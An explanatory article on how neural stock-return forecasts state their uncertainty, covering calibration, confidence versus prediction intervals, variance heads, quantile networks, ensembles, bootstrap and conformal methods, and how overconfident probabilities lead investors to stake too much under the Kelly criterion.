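# Confidence estimates in neural stock-market forecasting and the cost of overconfidence

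## What a stock forecast says and what its confidence would mean

Neural stock-market forecasting uses neural networks to predict how share prices will move. A neural network is a statistical model with many adjustable parameters, which a computer tunes until the model's outputs fit past examples. Here the examples are mostly returns, the percentage gains or losses on a share over a day, a month or a year, and the output is usually one number per stock. A fund that trades on these forecasts also needs to know how wrong they could be, so that it can decide how much money to risk on each one. A confidence estimate expresses this as a probability, a range or a score. An overconfident estimate understates the possible error, and an investor who acts on it will tend to risk too much.

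### From data to trades

The inputs are past prices, company characteristics, news, or a mixture. *Uncertainty-Aware Lookahead Factor Models for Quantitative Investing* (Chauhan, Alberg and Lipton, 2020) describes several earlier networks, including one that predicted the direction of a market index from price indicators and another that used events its designers had extracted from news reports. Academic work on US stocks relies heavily on characteristics, such as a company's debts, its recent price rise or the volatility of its shares. *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing* (Liao, Neuhierl and colleagues, 2025) used 123 characteristics and a small network with hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units.

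Training usually pools all stocks and all months and searches for the function $g$ with the smallest total squared error:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{i}\sum_{t} \bigl(y_{i,t} - g(x_{i,t-1})\bigr)^2$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is the excess return of stock $i$ in month $t$ (its return minus the interest on a safe asset), and $x_{i,t-1}$ holds the company's characteristics one month earlier. Feeding the latest characteristics into the model gives the forecast for next month. This forecast estimates the expected return, which is the average over all the ways the month could go.

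Some networks instead predict a stock's direction (up or down) or its rank relative to other stocks. Chauhan and colleagues used a network to forecast company earnings a year ahead, then picked stocks that looked cheap relative to the forecast earnings.

Investors turn forecasts into trades in a few standard ways. The most common in research is sorting, in which the investor ranks all stocks by forecast each month and divides them into ten equal groups, called deciles. A long-short portfolio buys the top decile and sells the bottom decile short, which means borrowing those shares and selling them to profit if their price falls. Both sides share most of the market's general movement, so much of it cancels out and the portfolio's return depends mainly on whether the ranking was right.

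Researchers commonly judge such a portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, the mean excess return divided by its standard deviation. A stock with a forecast excess return of 1% for the month and a volatility (standard deviation of monthly returns) of 8% has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 1/8, or 0.125, if the forecast is right. Multiplying by the square root of 12 gives the annual ratio, about 0.43.

An investor can also size each position. Under the textbook mean-variance rule, which Liao and colleagues take as their baseline, the share of wealth to put in a single risky stock is

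$$w = \frac{\hat\mu}{\gamma\sigma^2}$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the forecast, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\gamma$ a number for the investor's dislike of risk. With $\gamma = 5$, the example stock gets 0.01 / (5 × 0.0064), or about 31% of the investor's wealth. If the forecast doubles, so does the position. If the volatility estimate halves, the position quadruples.

An ordinary network supplies only the 1% in that calculation. This is a point forecast, a single predicted number with no statement of uncertainty. The 8% has to come from elsewhere, typically the stock's past returns. Liao and colleagues observe that research on machine learning in asset pricing has typically treated such point forecasts as the true expected returns.

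### How weak the signal is

Monthly stock returns are very hard to predict. Prices already reflect what investors expect, so most of what moves a share next month is news that nobody has yet. The historical reference for how much remains predictable is Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, who compared many methods on US stocks and found trees and neural networks the best of them. Their yardstick was the out-of-sample R-squared, which they computed on months that the models had not seen in training:

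$$R^2_{\text{oos}} = 1 - \frac{\sum (r - \hat r)^2}{\sum r^2}$$

A perfect forecaster would get 100%, and one who always forecast zero would get 0%. The best neural networks got about 0.4% a month.

That R-squared of 0.4% overstates how much the forecasts reduce an investor's typical error, because it measures squared errors. The network removes only about 0.2% of the standard deviation of returns, since √(1 − 0.004) is 0.998. For the example stock, with volatility of 8%, the typical error after the forecast is 7.98%. *Predicting individual stock returns using optimized neural networks*, a master's thesis (Song, 2019), reports an R-squared twice as high, 0.80%, on US stocks from 1980 to 2018, which would remove 0.4% of the standard deviation.

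Stock returns contain so little signal and so much noise that a flexible model easily learns the noise. Chauhan and colleagues first tried to predict relative returns directly, using a network designed for sequences. It beat the other approaches on the data used for fitting but did not do meaningfully better than a linear model on later data, so they switched to forecasting earnings.

The same arithmetic limits how large a sensible forecast can be. If a model's forecasts equal the true expected returns and its R-squared is 0.4%, then for stocks with 8% volatility the typical forecast is about √0.004 × 8%, or 0.5%, away from zero. The 1% in the running example is twice that. If a network with the same R-squared regularly forecast 3% or 4% for such stocks, those forecasts would be too large, however well it ranked the stocks.

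These forecasts can still be valuable. Gu and colleagues found large economic gains from them, in some cases double the performance of leading regression-based strategies. The gain comes from spreading money over many small bets. If their surprises were independent, a hundred stocks like the example would together still have an expected return of 1%, but a volatility of only 0.8%. Real surprises are far from independent, though a long-short portfolio partly cancels what they have in common. So a model can earn money across a thousand stocks even when its forecast for any one of them is close to a coin toss.

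### Distributions, calibration and sharpness

A predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome, shows how close the point forecast is to a coin toss. Suppose next month's excess return on the example stock follows a normal distribution with mean 1% and standard deviation 8%. (Actual returns have more extreme months than this distribution allows, but it is adequate for the arithmetic.) The stock then has a 55% chance of beating the safe asset and about a one in twelve chance of trailing it by more than 10 percentage points. If a second stock has the same volatility, a forecast of zero and independent surprises, the first will beat it only 53.5% of the time, even though a ranking by point forecast puts the first on top.

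A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the stocks to which it gives a 55% chance of a gain, about 55% do gain. One stock's result in one month can't confirm or refute a 55% forecast, so calibration is a property of many forecasts together. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Financial Foundation Models*, a survey of large pretrained models in finance, Zhao, Sun and Xu (2026) use "confidence" to mean only a score attached to a prediction, and they caution that a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily correspond to being right 90% of the time.

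Overconfidence is the form of miscalibration in which probabilities are too extreme or intervals too narrow. If the forecaster of the example stock keeps the point forecast of 1% but puts the standard deviation at 4% instead of the true 8%, the stated chance of a gain rises from 55% to 60%. The range meant to hold the return 95% of the time runs from −6.8% to 8.8%, but its coverage, the share of outcomes that land inside it, is about 67%.

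A calibrated forecaster can still be no help in choosing between two stocks, however. It could give every stock in every month the same distribution, copied from the long-run history of the whole market. If the future resembled that history, the probabilities would be about right on average. This forecaster lacks sharpness, which is the concentration of a predictive distribution. Sharpness is useful only in a calibrated forecaster, because any forecaster can produce a narrow distribution, whether or not it is accurate.

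### Two intervals for one forecast

A forecast of "1%, with a 95% interval" is ambiguous because it could refer to either of two intervals, whose widths differ by a factor of about fifteen. A confidence interval for the expected return is meant to contain the true mean, while a prediction interval is meant to contain the return the investor will actually get. As Weisstein explains in the MathWorld entry *Prediction Interval*, the two differ because a prediction interval has to allow for both error in the estimated parameters and the random variation of the future observation.

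In the simplest case, the 1% forecast is the stock's average monthly return over 20 years, or 240 months. The standard error of that average is 8% / √240, about 0.52%, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. The prediction interval adds the variance of the surprise to the variance of the average, so it uses a standard deviation of 8% × √(1 + 1/240), or about 8.02%.

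| 95% interval | What it should contain | From 20 years of data | From 80 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | the true expected return | 0.0% to 2.0% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Prediction interval | next month's return | −14.7% to 16.7% | −14.7% to 16.7% |

Using four times as much historical data halves the width of the confidence interval but leaves the prediction interval unchanged to one decimal place. If an investor mistook the 20-year confidence interval for a range of likely returns, the following month's return would fall inside it about 10% of the time.

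Liao and colleagues build intervals of the narrow kind for neural networks. These intervals cover the expected return, so realised returns that fall outside them don't show that they are wrong. Liao and colleagues also show that training a network on thousands of stocks mostly doesn't estimate the expected return far more precisely than an average over 240 months. Stocks move together in response to shared shocks, so adding more of them to the same months brings little new information, and the forecast error shrinks with the number of months, not the number of stock-months. (Their proof covers networks of limited complexity, not those with far more parameters than data points.) Treating the stocks' errors as independent would therefore give intervals that are much too narrow.

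The prediction interval and the confidence interval correspond roughly to two kinds of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in outcomes that remains given the information used, and it accounts for nearly all the width of the prediction interval. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or the wrong form of model, and more data or a better model could in principle reduce it. The confidence interval captures the uncertainty from limited data, but it is usually calculated as if the model's form were correct, so an investor can't treat it as a full measure of how wrong the model might be.

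Writers differ on how fixed this division is. *Financial Time Series Uncertainty* (Eggen, Espe and colleagues, 2026), a review of probabilistic methods, attributes aleatoric uncertainty to inherent randomness in the data. Zhao and colleagues define it relative to a stated set of information. Their definition seems better for stocks, because some of what looks like chance to one investor is predictable to another who has more information. Chauhan and colleagues simulated an investor who chose stocks using every company's earnings a year in advance. From 2000 to 2019, this investor would have earned 40% a year, against 14% for one who used current earnings.

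The level of noise also varies across companies and over time. Chauhan and colleagues expect the earnings of a mature consumer-goods company to be less uncertain than those of a fast-growing technology company, and any company's earnings to be harder to forecast after a financial crisis. A single error margin for all stocks and all months would then be too wide for some and too narrow for others. They also point out that the aleatoric-epistemic split omits some sources of uncertainty, such as regime shifts, which are market changes that alter the relation between a model's inputs and returns. After such a shift, an interval estimated from the old data can fail whether it describes aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

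### Accuracy, calibration and decisions

Zhao and colleagues separate three things to evaluate: how good the forecast is, whether its stated uncertainty matches the errors that occur, and whether acting on that uncertainty improves decisions after costs and constraints. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others. The overconfident forecaster above, who states a standard deviation of 4% instead of 8%, has the same R-squared as an honest one, because R-squared is calculated from the 1% point forecast, not the standard deviation. The forecaster who copied the market's history is reasonably calibrated but has almost no predictive accuracy.

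The rule that turns forecasts into trades determines whether uncertainty affects a decision. A decile sort uses only the order of the point forecasts, so doubling the width of every interval would not change any trades. Under the mean-variance rule, the same change would cut each position to a quarter of its size.

Liao and colleagues go further and let the investor plan for the worst expected return inside the confidence interval. The position becomes

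$$w = \operatorname{sgn}(\hat\mu)\,\frac{\max(|\hat\mu| - q,\ 0)}{\gamma\sigma^2}$$

where $q$ is half the interval's width. When the interval includes zero, the investor holds nothing. The 20-year interval for the example stock just does so (its half-width is 1.01%), and the 31% position disappears. A less cautious investor might use a 50% interval, with a half-width of 0.35%, and would hold about 20%. The rule is sensible on paper, but it earns its keep only if the positions it shrinks are, on the whole, the ones that would have done badly for their risk.

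Even badly calibrated intervals can help an investor compare forecasts. If every interval were half as wide as it should be, the less certain forecasts would still have the wider intervals. Calibration and profit therefore need to be tested separately, and so far few studies have tested both. Zhao and colleagues sorted 24 finance studies by method and by task. All six whose main method was a predictive distribution or a similar statistical measure tested it on forecasting and risk estimation, and none on trading or portfolio choice.

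## Why accurate forecasts carry no confidence, and how networks are made to state it

Most return-forecasting networks minimise squared error, and that choice removes the uncertainty from their output. Suppose many stock-months share the same characteristics $x$, so that the network has to give them all the same forecast $c$. The average squared error over those cases splits into two parts:

$$E\bigl[(y-c)^2 \mid x\bigr] = \operatorname{Var}(y \mid x) + \bigl(E[y \mid x]-c\bigr)^2$$

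The first part, the spread of returns around their mean, does not depend on the forecast $c$, so training can shrink only the second part, which is zero when $c$ equals the mean return. Training therefore moves the forecast towards the mean but does not train the network to record the spread.

Two stocks can have the same forecast excess return of 1% for next month but monthly volatilities of 4% and 15%. If returns are normal, the less volatile stock has about a 40% chance of a loss relative to the safe asset, and the more volatile one about 47%. The gap is much wider for large losses, with the chance of losing more than 10% being 0.3% for the less volatile stock and 23% for the other. The network outputs 1% for both, and a more accurate forecast of the mean still wouldn't show this difference in risk.

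The network's past errors are a poor substitute for a confidence estimate, because the typical error pooled over these two stocks is about 11%, which is far too large for one and too small for the other. *Estimation with Uncertainty via Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Lee and Seok, 2020) describes a more extreme case, in which an ordinary network is given pure noise in place of real data. The network still returns a forecast in the same form as any other, because it cannot output "I don't know", which would be the right answer.

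### Classifier scores

Networks that predict a stock's direction do output something that looks like a probability. The last layer produces a raw score $z_k$ for each class, such as "up" and "down", and the softmax function converts the scores:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax outputs are positive and sum to one whatever the raw scores are. Scores of 0.2 for "up" and 0 for "down" give "up" a probability of 55%. Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise this to 88% without changing the predicted direction for any stock or the accuracy.

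Training does push a classifier's stated probabilities towards the true ones to some extent. Classifiers usually minimise log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. For a classifier that is right 55% of the time, the average loss per forecast is 0.688 if it states 55% confidence, 0.693 if it states 50% and 1.02 if it states 88%. But training minimises the loss on past examples, which a flexible network can memorise.

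*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes how training can make a network overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. The paper compares two networks on a standard set of photographs. An old five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. Late in the larger network's training, its error rate on held-out photographs fell from 29% to 27%, but its log loss, which measures the quality of its probabilities, got worse. Stock data seem especially prone to this problem, because the direction of a stock is close to a coin toss and a network that fits past directions closely has mostly memorised noise.

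Guo and colleagues also proposed a repair called temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out data. It would undo the factor of ten in the example above. Accuracy doesn't change because the classes stay in the same order.

Although earlier work found that large networks tend to be overconfident, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer image classifiers are underconfident on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older model (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a larger average gap between confidence and accuracy (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's gap to 0.016. On badly corrupted images, however, recalibration sometimes made a model's calibration worse, because the correction fitted on clean images no longer applied. The same could happen in finance, where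 the held-out data always come from an earlier market.

Logistic regression is a simple classifier with few parameters, but it can still be inherently overconfident even with a large data set, according to a proof cited in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) show that a classifier's calibration and its ability to tell classes apart are best at different points in training, so stopping when the total loss is lowest is a compromise between the two. They recommend stopping when the classifier separates the classes best and fixing the calibration afterwards.

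So an investor can't tell from a model's size or accuracy whether its scores are too high or too low, and has to measure the error. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, measured it for three commercial language models that read company news and return probabilities for a stock's move over five days. All three were overconfident, with average gaps between 0.21 and 0.36. For one of them, temperature scaling reduced the gap from 0.26 to 0.155, which is still large. A single temperature can correct general overconfidence, but not probabilities that are too high for some stocks and too low for others.

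### Why the sample size misleads

A data set of 500 stocks over 240 months contains 120,000 stock-months, but because the stocks share shocks, it gives much less precise estimates of expected returns than 120,000 independent observations would. Suppose the goal is only to estimate one mean return common to all 500 stocks. Each has a monthly volatility of 8%, and half of its variance comes from a market shock that hits every stock equally. If the stocks' surprises were independent, the standard error would be 8% / √120,000, or about 0.02%. But averaging across stocks does not reduce the market shock, which contributes 5.7% / √240, or 0.37%. The standard error would still be 0.37% with 5,000 stocks, and reducing it to 0.02% would take about 5,000 years of data.

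Liao and colleagues prove a general version of this for networks that forecast from company characteristics. They assume that each return has the form

$$y_{i,t} = \alpha(x_{i,t-1}) + \beta(x_{i,t-1})' f_t + u_{i,t}$$

where $f_t$ holds the returns on common factors (such as the whole market), $\beta$ is the stock's exposure to them, $\alpha$ is the part of its expected return that the factors don't explain, and $u_{i,t}$ is a surprise specific to the stock. Let $z$ be the true expected return of a stock or portfolio and $\hat z$ the network's forecast of it. Their theorem is that

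$$\hat z - z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} B_{t-1}\bigl(f_t - E f_t\bigr) + o_P(T^{-1/2})$$

The forecast's error is very nearly an average of the factors' surprises over the $T$ training months. The multiplier $B_{t-1}$ is the training stocks' average exposure in that month, weighted by their influence on the forecast, and the last term is a remainder that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt T$. The stock-specific surprises have dropped out. If the factors happened to do well during the training period, the network's forecasts will be too high for stocks exposed to them, and adding more such stocks won't help. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, whereas with independent data from $N$ stocks it would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{NT}$.

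*Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (2026) contains a similar warning about Sharpe ratios. When stocks depend on each other, errors in the estimated signal can be too large for the usual confidence intervals on a strategy's Sharpe ratio to be valid, even when data from many stocks are pooled.

The theorem also offers a way to calculate the uncertainty. The distribution of the error turns out to be the same for a neural network as for a much simpler method, such as a regression on sine and cosine waves (a Fourier series). Standard errors are hard to derive for a network but easy for the Fourier regression, so Liao and colleagues calculate them for the regression and attach them to the network's forecast. The Fourier forecast is a weighted sum of past returns. Writing $h_{i,t}$ for the weight on stock $i$ in month $t$, and $\hat e_{i,t}$ for the residual (the actual return minus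 the fitted one), their formula amounts to

$$\widehat{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_t \Bigl(\sum_i h_{i,t}\,\hat e_{i,t}\Bigr)^2}$$

The method sums each month's residuals before squaring the total, so errors in the same direction reinforce each other. Squaring each residual first would treat the stocks as independent. The network still makes the forecast, because a Fourier regression works poorly with many characteristics.

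Their other method is a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by refitting the model to artificial histories:

1. Draw one random number per month from a standard normal distribution, and multiply every stock's residual in that month by it.
2. Add the results to the fitted returns to get an artificial history.
3. Starting from the trained network, train for only $k$ more passes through this history, where $k$ might be 10 or 20.
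4. Repeat this, for example 100 times. The distance from the original forecast within which 95% of the new ones fall is the half-width of a 95% interval.

The k-step bootstrap is named for its short retraining, which works because the trained network's weights are already close to those that full retraining would reach. An ordinary bootstrap would train 100 networks from scratch.

To test both methods, Liao and colleagues simulated returns for 500 stocks over 240 months, with 80 characteristics per stock and three common factors matched to US data from 2015 to 2017. They knew the true expected return because they had built the simulation. In 1,000 repetitions, the errors from both methods, measured in standard errors, closely followed the normal curve that the theory predicts. They then gave each stock its own random number in the first step of the bootstrap, which broke the link between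 stocks in the same month and made the intervals vastly understate the uncertainty. This mistake is easy to make because one of the versions of this change that they tried is the standard bootstrap.

The simulation tested the formula under favourable conditions, though. Its networks were very small, with three layers of four units, and they predicted the average return of all 500 stocks. The factors' average returns stayed constant, as the theory assumes, whereas a regime shift would change them. The theory also excludes overparameterised networks (those with far more parameters than data points), so an investor who uses one can't assume the formula applies. That matters because Liao and colleagues cite work in which such networks have attractive properties for building portfolios.

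These intervals also describe only the expected return. To predict the range of returns that could occur, a network must estimate the noise.

### Estimating the noise

The most direct way is to give the network a second output for the standard deviation, often called a variance head. Chauhan and colleagues did this for company earnings. Instead of squared error, their network minimised a loss based on the normal distribution:

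$$\sum_i \left[\log \sigma(x_i) + \frac{\bigl(y_i - \mu(x_i)\bigr)^2}{2\sigma(x_i)^2}\right]$$

The first term penalises a large predicted standard deviation, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to it. If the typical error is 8%, the average loss is 2.58 for a predicted standard deviation of 8%, 3.39 for 4% and 2.90 for 16% (with errors and standard deviations in percent). The loss is lowest when the standard deviation matches the typical error, and it rises more when the standard deviation is halved than when it is doubled. The network can predict 4% for one stock and 15% for another if their characteristics differ.

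A variance head captures aleatoric uncertainty, including how it varies across companies and over time. It does not capture epistemic uncertainty, because nothing in the loss trains it to output a wider range for a company unlike any in the training data. Overfitting can also make its ranges too narrow. If the network has partly memorised the training data, and its typical error is 6% there but 8% on new data, the variance head will output about 6%, and its 95% intervals will contain only about 86% of new outcomes.

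The normal distribution is another weakness, since extreme months are more common than it allows. Quantile networks avoid it by forecasting thresholds that the return should fall below with given probabilities. For a probability $\tau$, the loss on an error $\xi$ (the return minus the forecast threshold) is

$$\rho_\tau(\xi) = \begin{cases} \tau\,\xi & \text{if } \xi > 0 \\ (\tau-1)\,\xi & \text{if } \xi < 0 \end{cases}$$

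For the 5% quantile, each percentage point by which a return falls below the threshold adds 19 times as much to the training loss as each point above it. The average loss is lowest when one return in twenty falls below the threshold. If returns were normally distributed, the two stocks in the example would have 5% quantiles of −5.6% and −23.7%, and an investor could tell them apart immediately.

Baruník, Hronec and Tobek (2025), in *Forecasting stock return distributions around the globe with quantile neural networks*, built a network that forecasts 37 quantiles of each stock's monthly return, from 0.005% to 99.995%. A smooth curve through these quantiles gives the whole distribution. The network works in two stages because a stock's risk depends partly on the company and partly on how volatile the whole market is. The first stage uses company characteristics to forecast quantiles of returns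 divided by the average volatility of all stocks. The second stage multiplies these quantiles by the current average volatility and by an adjustment, the same for every stock, that a small network calculates from market-wide volatility.

The distribution a quantile network predicts can be lopsided or have fat tails, but like a variance head, the network doesn't directly measure its own estimation error. That matters most in the extremes. The lowest of the 37 quantiles marks a one-in-20,000 event, and the stock-months that could inform it cluster in a few market crashes, so the effective number of examples is much smaller than the raw count.

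### Estimating the model's own uncertainty

A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks from different random starting points and see how much their forecasts differ. Such a group is called an ensemble. Dropout is a cheaper approximation, in which the user switches off a random selection of a single network's units for each forecast and repeats this several times. Chauhan and colleagues used ten such draws with a quarter of the units switched off, and added the two kinds of variance:

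$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance across draws} + \text{predicted noise variance}$$

For monthly returns, the second term, the noise, would dominate. If the networks' forecasts for a stock have a standard deviation of 0.5% and the noise has one of 8%, the total standard deviation is 8.02%. The disagreement between networks barely widens the prediction interval, though 0.5% is large relative to a forecast of 1%.

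Disagreement can also be too small. Zhao and colleagues point out that highly correlated members can agree while sharing the same failure. Liao and colleagues' theorem suggests that this is a serious problem for stocks. If all members train on the same 240 months, they all learn from the same run of factor surprises, which are the main source of error in the forecast. Changing the random starting point does not vary these surprises. To capture them, the members would have to train on different months or on resampled ones, as in the k-step bootstrap. Dropout leaves the months unchanged too, and Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, notes that researchers have disputed its interpretation as an approximate Bayesian method.

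A full Bayesian network replaces each fixed parameter with a probability distribution. It draws a new set of parameters for each forecast, and the spread of forecasts over many draws reflects how uncertain the parameters remain given the data. In principle this is the cleanest way to treat epistemic uncertainty, and a noise term can represent aleatoric uncertainty, but the random draws make training slow and unstable. Lee and Seok tried a three-layer Bayesian network on stock data. Its forecasts had a correlation of only 0.02 with the outcomes, against 0.065 for an ordinary network. Its estimated uncertainty had a correlation of 0.10 with the size of its errors, though this varied widely between runs. They did better with an ordinary network that takes random noise as an extra input, so that repeated runs give different forecasts. They trained it against a second network that learns to distinguish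 its outputs from real ones, and its uncertainty had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.32 with the errors.

Bayesian methods have the same sample-size problem. Any model that treats 120,000 stock-months as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty in its parameters. Liao and colleagues credit Allena (2021) with a Bayesian approach that builds the dependence between stocks into the model's prior assumptions.

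Evidential regression tries to get both kinds of uncertainty from one network in a single pass. The network outputs four numbers that describe a distribution over the unknown mean and variance (a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution). With the usual symbols, $\gamma$ is the forecast and

$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

Here $\nu$ acts like the number of observations behind the estimate of the mean. The fit to observed returns depends on $\beta$ and $\nu$ only through $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$, so a network can raise both together, keep this combination fixed, and fit the data equally well with a different split between the two kinds of uncertainty. A penalty that the designer adds to the loss usually determines the split, so there is little reason to trust it. The total uncertainty can also be wrong. Sanderink cites a 2025 study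 by Wong and colleagues in which evidential regression was systematically miscalibrated under volatility clustering, the tendency of turbulent market days to follow one another.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the network unchanged and uses its errors on held-out cases to set the width of future intervals. With 99 held-out forecasts, for instance, the user sorts the absolute errors and takes the 95th smallest as the half-width of a 95% interval. The method works with any model and doesn't assume that returns are normally distributed.

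For classifiers it produces a set of possible labels. Kaya and Nguyen (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Reliable Stock Selections*, applied it to models that classify stocks as outperformers or underperformers. Each held-out case gets a nonconformity score, equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. For a new stock, the user tries each label $y$ in turn, calculates the score $a(y)$ it would have, and compares it with the $n$ held-out scores $a_i$:

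$$p(y) = \frac{\#\{i : a_i \ge a(y)\} + 1}{n+1}$$

The prediction set contains every label whose $p(y)$ exceeds the error rate the user will accept. Suppose a model gives a stock a 70% chance of outperforming, so "outperform" has a score of 0.3 and "underperform" has a score of 0.7. If 60 of 99 held-out scores are at least 0.3 and 14 are at least 0.7, $p$ is 0.61 for "outperform" and 0.15 for "underperform". At a 20% error rate the set contains only "outperform". At 10% it contains both labels, which marks the forecast as undecided, a result an ordinary classifier can't return.

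The intervals or sets are guaranteed to contain the true outcome at least as often as promised, provided the held-out and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This condition is hard to meet in a market. Kaya and Nguyen met it partly by splitting two years of data on 764 US stocks at random, so the held-out and test cases came from the same period. They also discarded the stocks in the middle of the performance ranking, which a real investor couldn't identify in advance. Their sets contained the true outcome about as often as promised, but this only checks the mechanics of the method and doesn't show that it would have worked on the following year.

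Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. An interval of ±24.7% around the forecast would contain practically every return of the 4% stock and 90% of the returns of the 15% stock. Overall coverage is 95%, as guaranteed, but the intervals are too narrow for the stock where a large loss is likely. Dividing each error by a predicted volatility before sorting mostly fixes this, but it requires a good volatility forecast.

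Conformal intervals include errors from every source, including epistemic ones, at the level seen in the held-out period, but they don't show how much comes from each source. Sanderink reviews several extensions for changing markets, some of which adjust the interval's width as new errors arrive. These can recover after a shift, but only once those errors begin to appear.

### Whether a ranking needs confidence

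The standard research portfolio does not need confidence estimates if the network ranks stocks well, because it sorts stocks into deciles using only the order of the forecasts. If the manager then holds equal amounts of many stocks, much of the stock-specific noise cancels out, so the missing error margins do less harm than they would for a single stock.

But sorting only postpones the harder decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) criticizes prediction papers in general for this, because they often form equally weighted groups and leave the portfolio problem for later. Equal weights are themselves a choice about risk. In an equally weighted pair of the two example stocks, with independent surprises, the 15% stock accounts for 93% of the variance. The mean-variance rule would put 14 times as much money in the calmer stock, but it needs an estimate of each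 stock's volatility to do so. Sorting can also take account of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Adjusted Sorting for Asset Pricing with Machine Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) rank stocks by the bounds of their prediction ranges instead of by the point forecasts.

An investor who can decline to trade also needs to know how confident a forecast is. *UQ-LOB* (2026), which forecasts price moves over a few seconds, measures confidence as the predicted move divided by its predicted standard deviation. By that measure, the two example stocks score 0.25 and 0.07. The paper's directional forecasts were considerably more accurate when confidence was highest. However, the clearest results cover only moves that turned out to be large, which a trader couldn't identify in advance.

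Betting less on uncertain forecasts can shrink the best bets. *When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026) found this with a tree-based model, not a neural network, that ranked up to 100 US stocks exposed to AI. A second model predicted how far each stock would end up from its forecast rank. The strongest signals also tended to have the largest predicted errors (the typical rank correlation was 0.62), because a stock ranked at the top can be off by 100 percentile points, while one ranked in the middle can be off by at most 50. Sanderink therefore cut positions only for the most uncertain 15% of stocks.

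The per-stock scores were nearly useless for the separate decision of whether to trade at all. The average rank correlation between the model's forecasts and returns over the next 20 trading days fell from 0.072 in the period up to 2023 to 0.010 afterwards, while the model kept producing complete rankings. In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink proves that no way of combining such scores can do better than chance at detecting a change in how companies' characteristics relate to returns if the characteristics keep the same joint distribution. A fixed uncertainty score is calculated from the characteristics alone, so its distribution is the same before and after the change.

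The argument doesn't depend on the type of model, so it also applies to a trained network's variance head, an ensemble's disagreement or a Bayesian network's spread. Real shifts usually change the characteristics too, which could affect the scores, but in Sanderink's data the effect was small. Given one good and one bad trading day, the combined scores identified the bad one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A measure of how accurate the model's recent rankings had been identified it 72% of the time, but that measure lags because a 20-day forecast can't be fully scored until the 20 days have passed.

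## How miscalibrated forecasts become investment losses

Overconfident forecasts cause losses mainly by leading investors to take positions that are too large. Even if a model picks the favourable side of every trade, an investor who stakes too much on each one can still lose money.

### Betting too much on a real advantage

The simplest case is a repeated bet at even odds. The investor stakes a fraction $f$ of current wealth, which rises by that fraction after a win and falls by it after a loss. Wealth compounds, so a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves only 99% of the starting amount. The useful measure is therefore the average growth in the logarithm of wealth. For an investor who wins with probability $p$, this log growth is

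$$g(f) = p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

For an even-odds bet that wins with probability $p$, the expected logarithmic growth of capital is highest when the fraction staked, $f$, satisfies $p/(1+f) = (1-p)/(1-f)$, which gives $f = 2p-1$. This is a case of the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly proposed in 1956.

Suppose a model predicts the direction of stocks correctly 52% of the time, and an investor gains as much when it is right as they lose when it is wrong. The stake that maximizes long-run growth is 4% of wealth. The table shows what happens if the model makes the same calls but states a different probability, and the investor believes it.

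| Stated probability | Kelly stake | Log growth per bet | Typical result after 250 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | +0.0006 | +16% |
| 52% | 4% | +0.0008 | +22% |
| 54% | 8% | 0.0000 | 0% |
| 55% | 10% | −0.0010 | −22% |
| 60% | 20% | −0.0123 | −95% |

In the typical result, with 130 wins and 120 losses, a model that overstates its chance of winning by three percentage points turns a 22% gain into a 22% loss, even though its accuracy is unchanged.

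Each 10% bet still has an expected profit of 0.4% of wealth. Averaged over all possible sequences of 250 bets, wealth would rise by about 170%, but a few very lucky sequences produce that average. Luck also makes the error hard to notice. After 250 bets, the investor who stakes 10% has about a 58% chance of being down, compared with 38% for the one who stakes the correct 4%. After 2,500 bets, their typical results are −92% and +640%, respectively.

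For small advantages there is a simpler formula. Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, write the true probability as $0.5+\delta$ and the stake as $a$, and approximate the growth as

$$g \approx 2a\delta - \frac{a^2}{2}$$

The first term is the expected profit, which is proportional to the stake. The second is the growth lost to compounding through gains and losses, which is proportional to the square of the stake. Growth peaks at $a = 2\delta$ and falls to zero at twice that stake, $a = 4\delta$. If the model misjudges the probability by $\xi$ and the investor still bets, growth is $2(\delta^2-\xi^2)$, which is positive only when the error is smaller than the advantage. In the example, the advantage is two percentage points and the error is three, so growth is negative.

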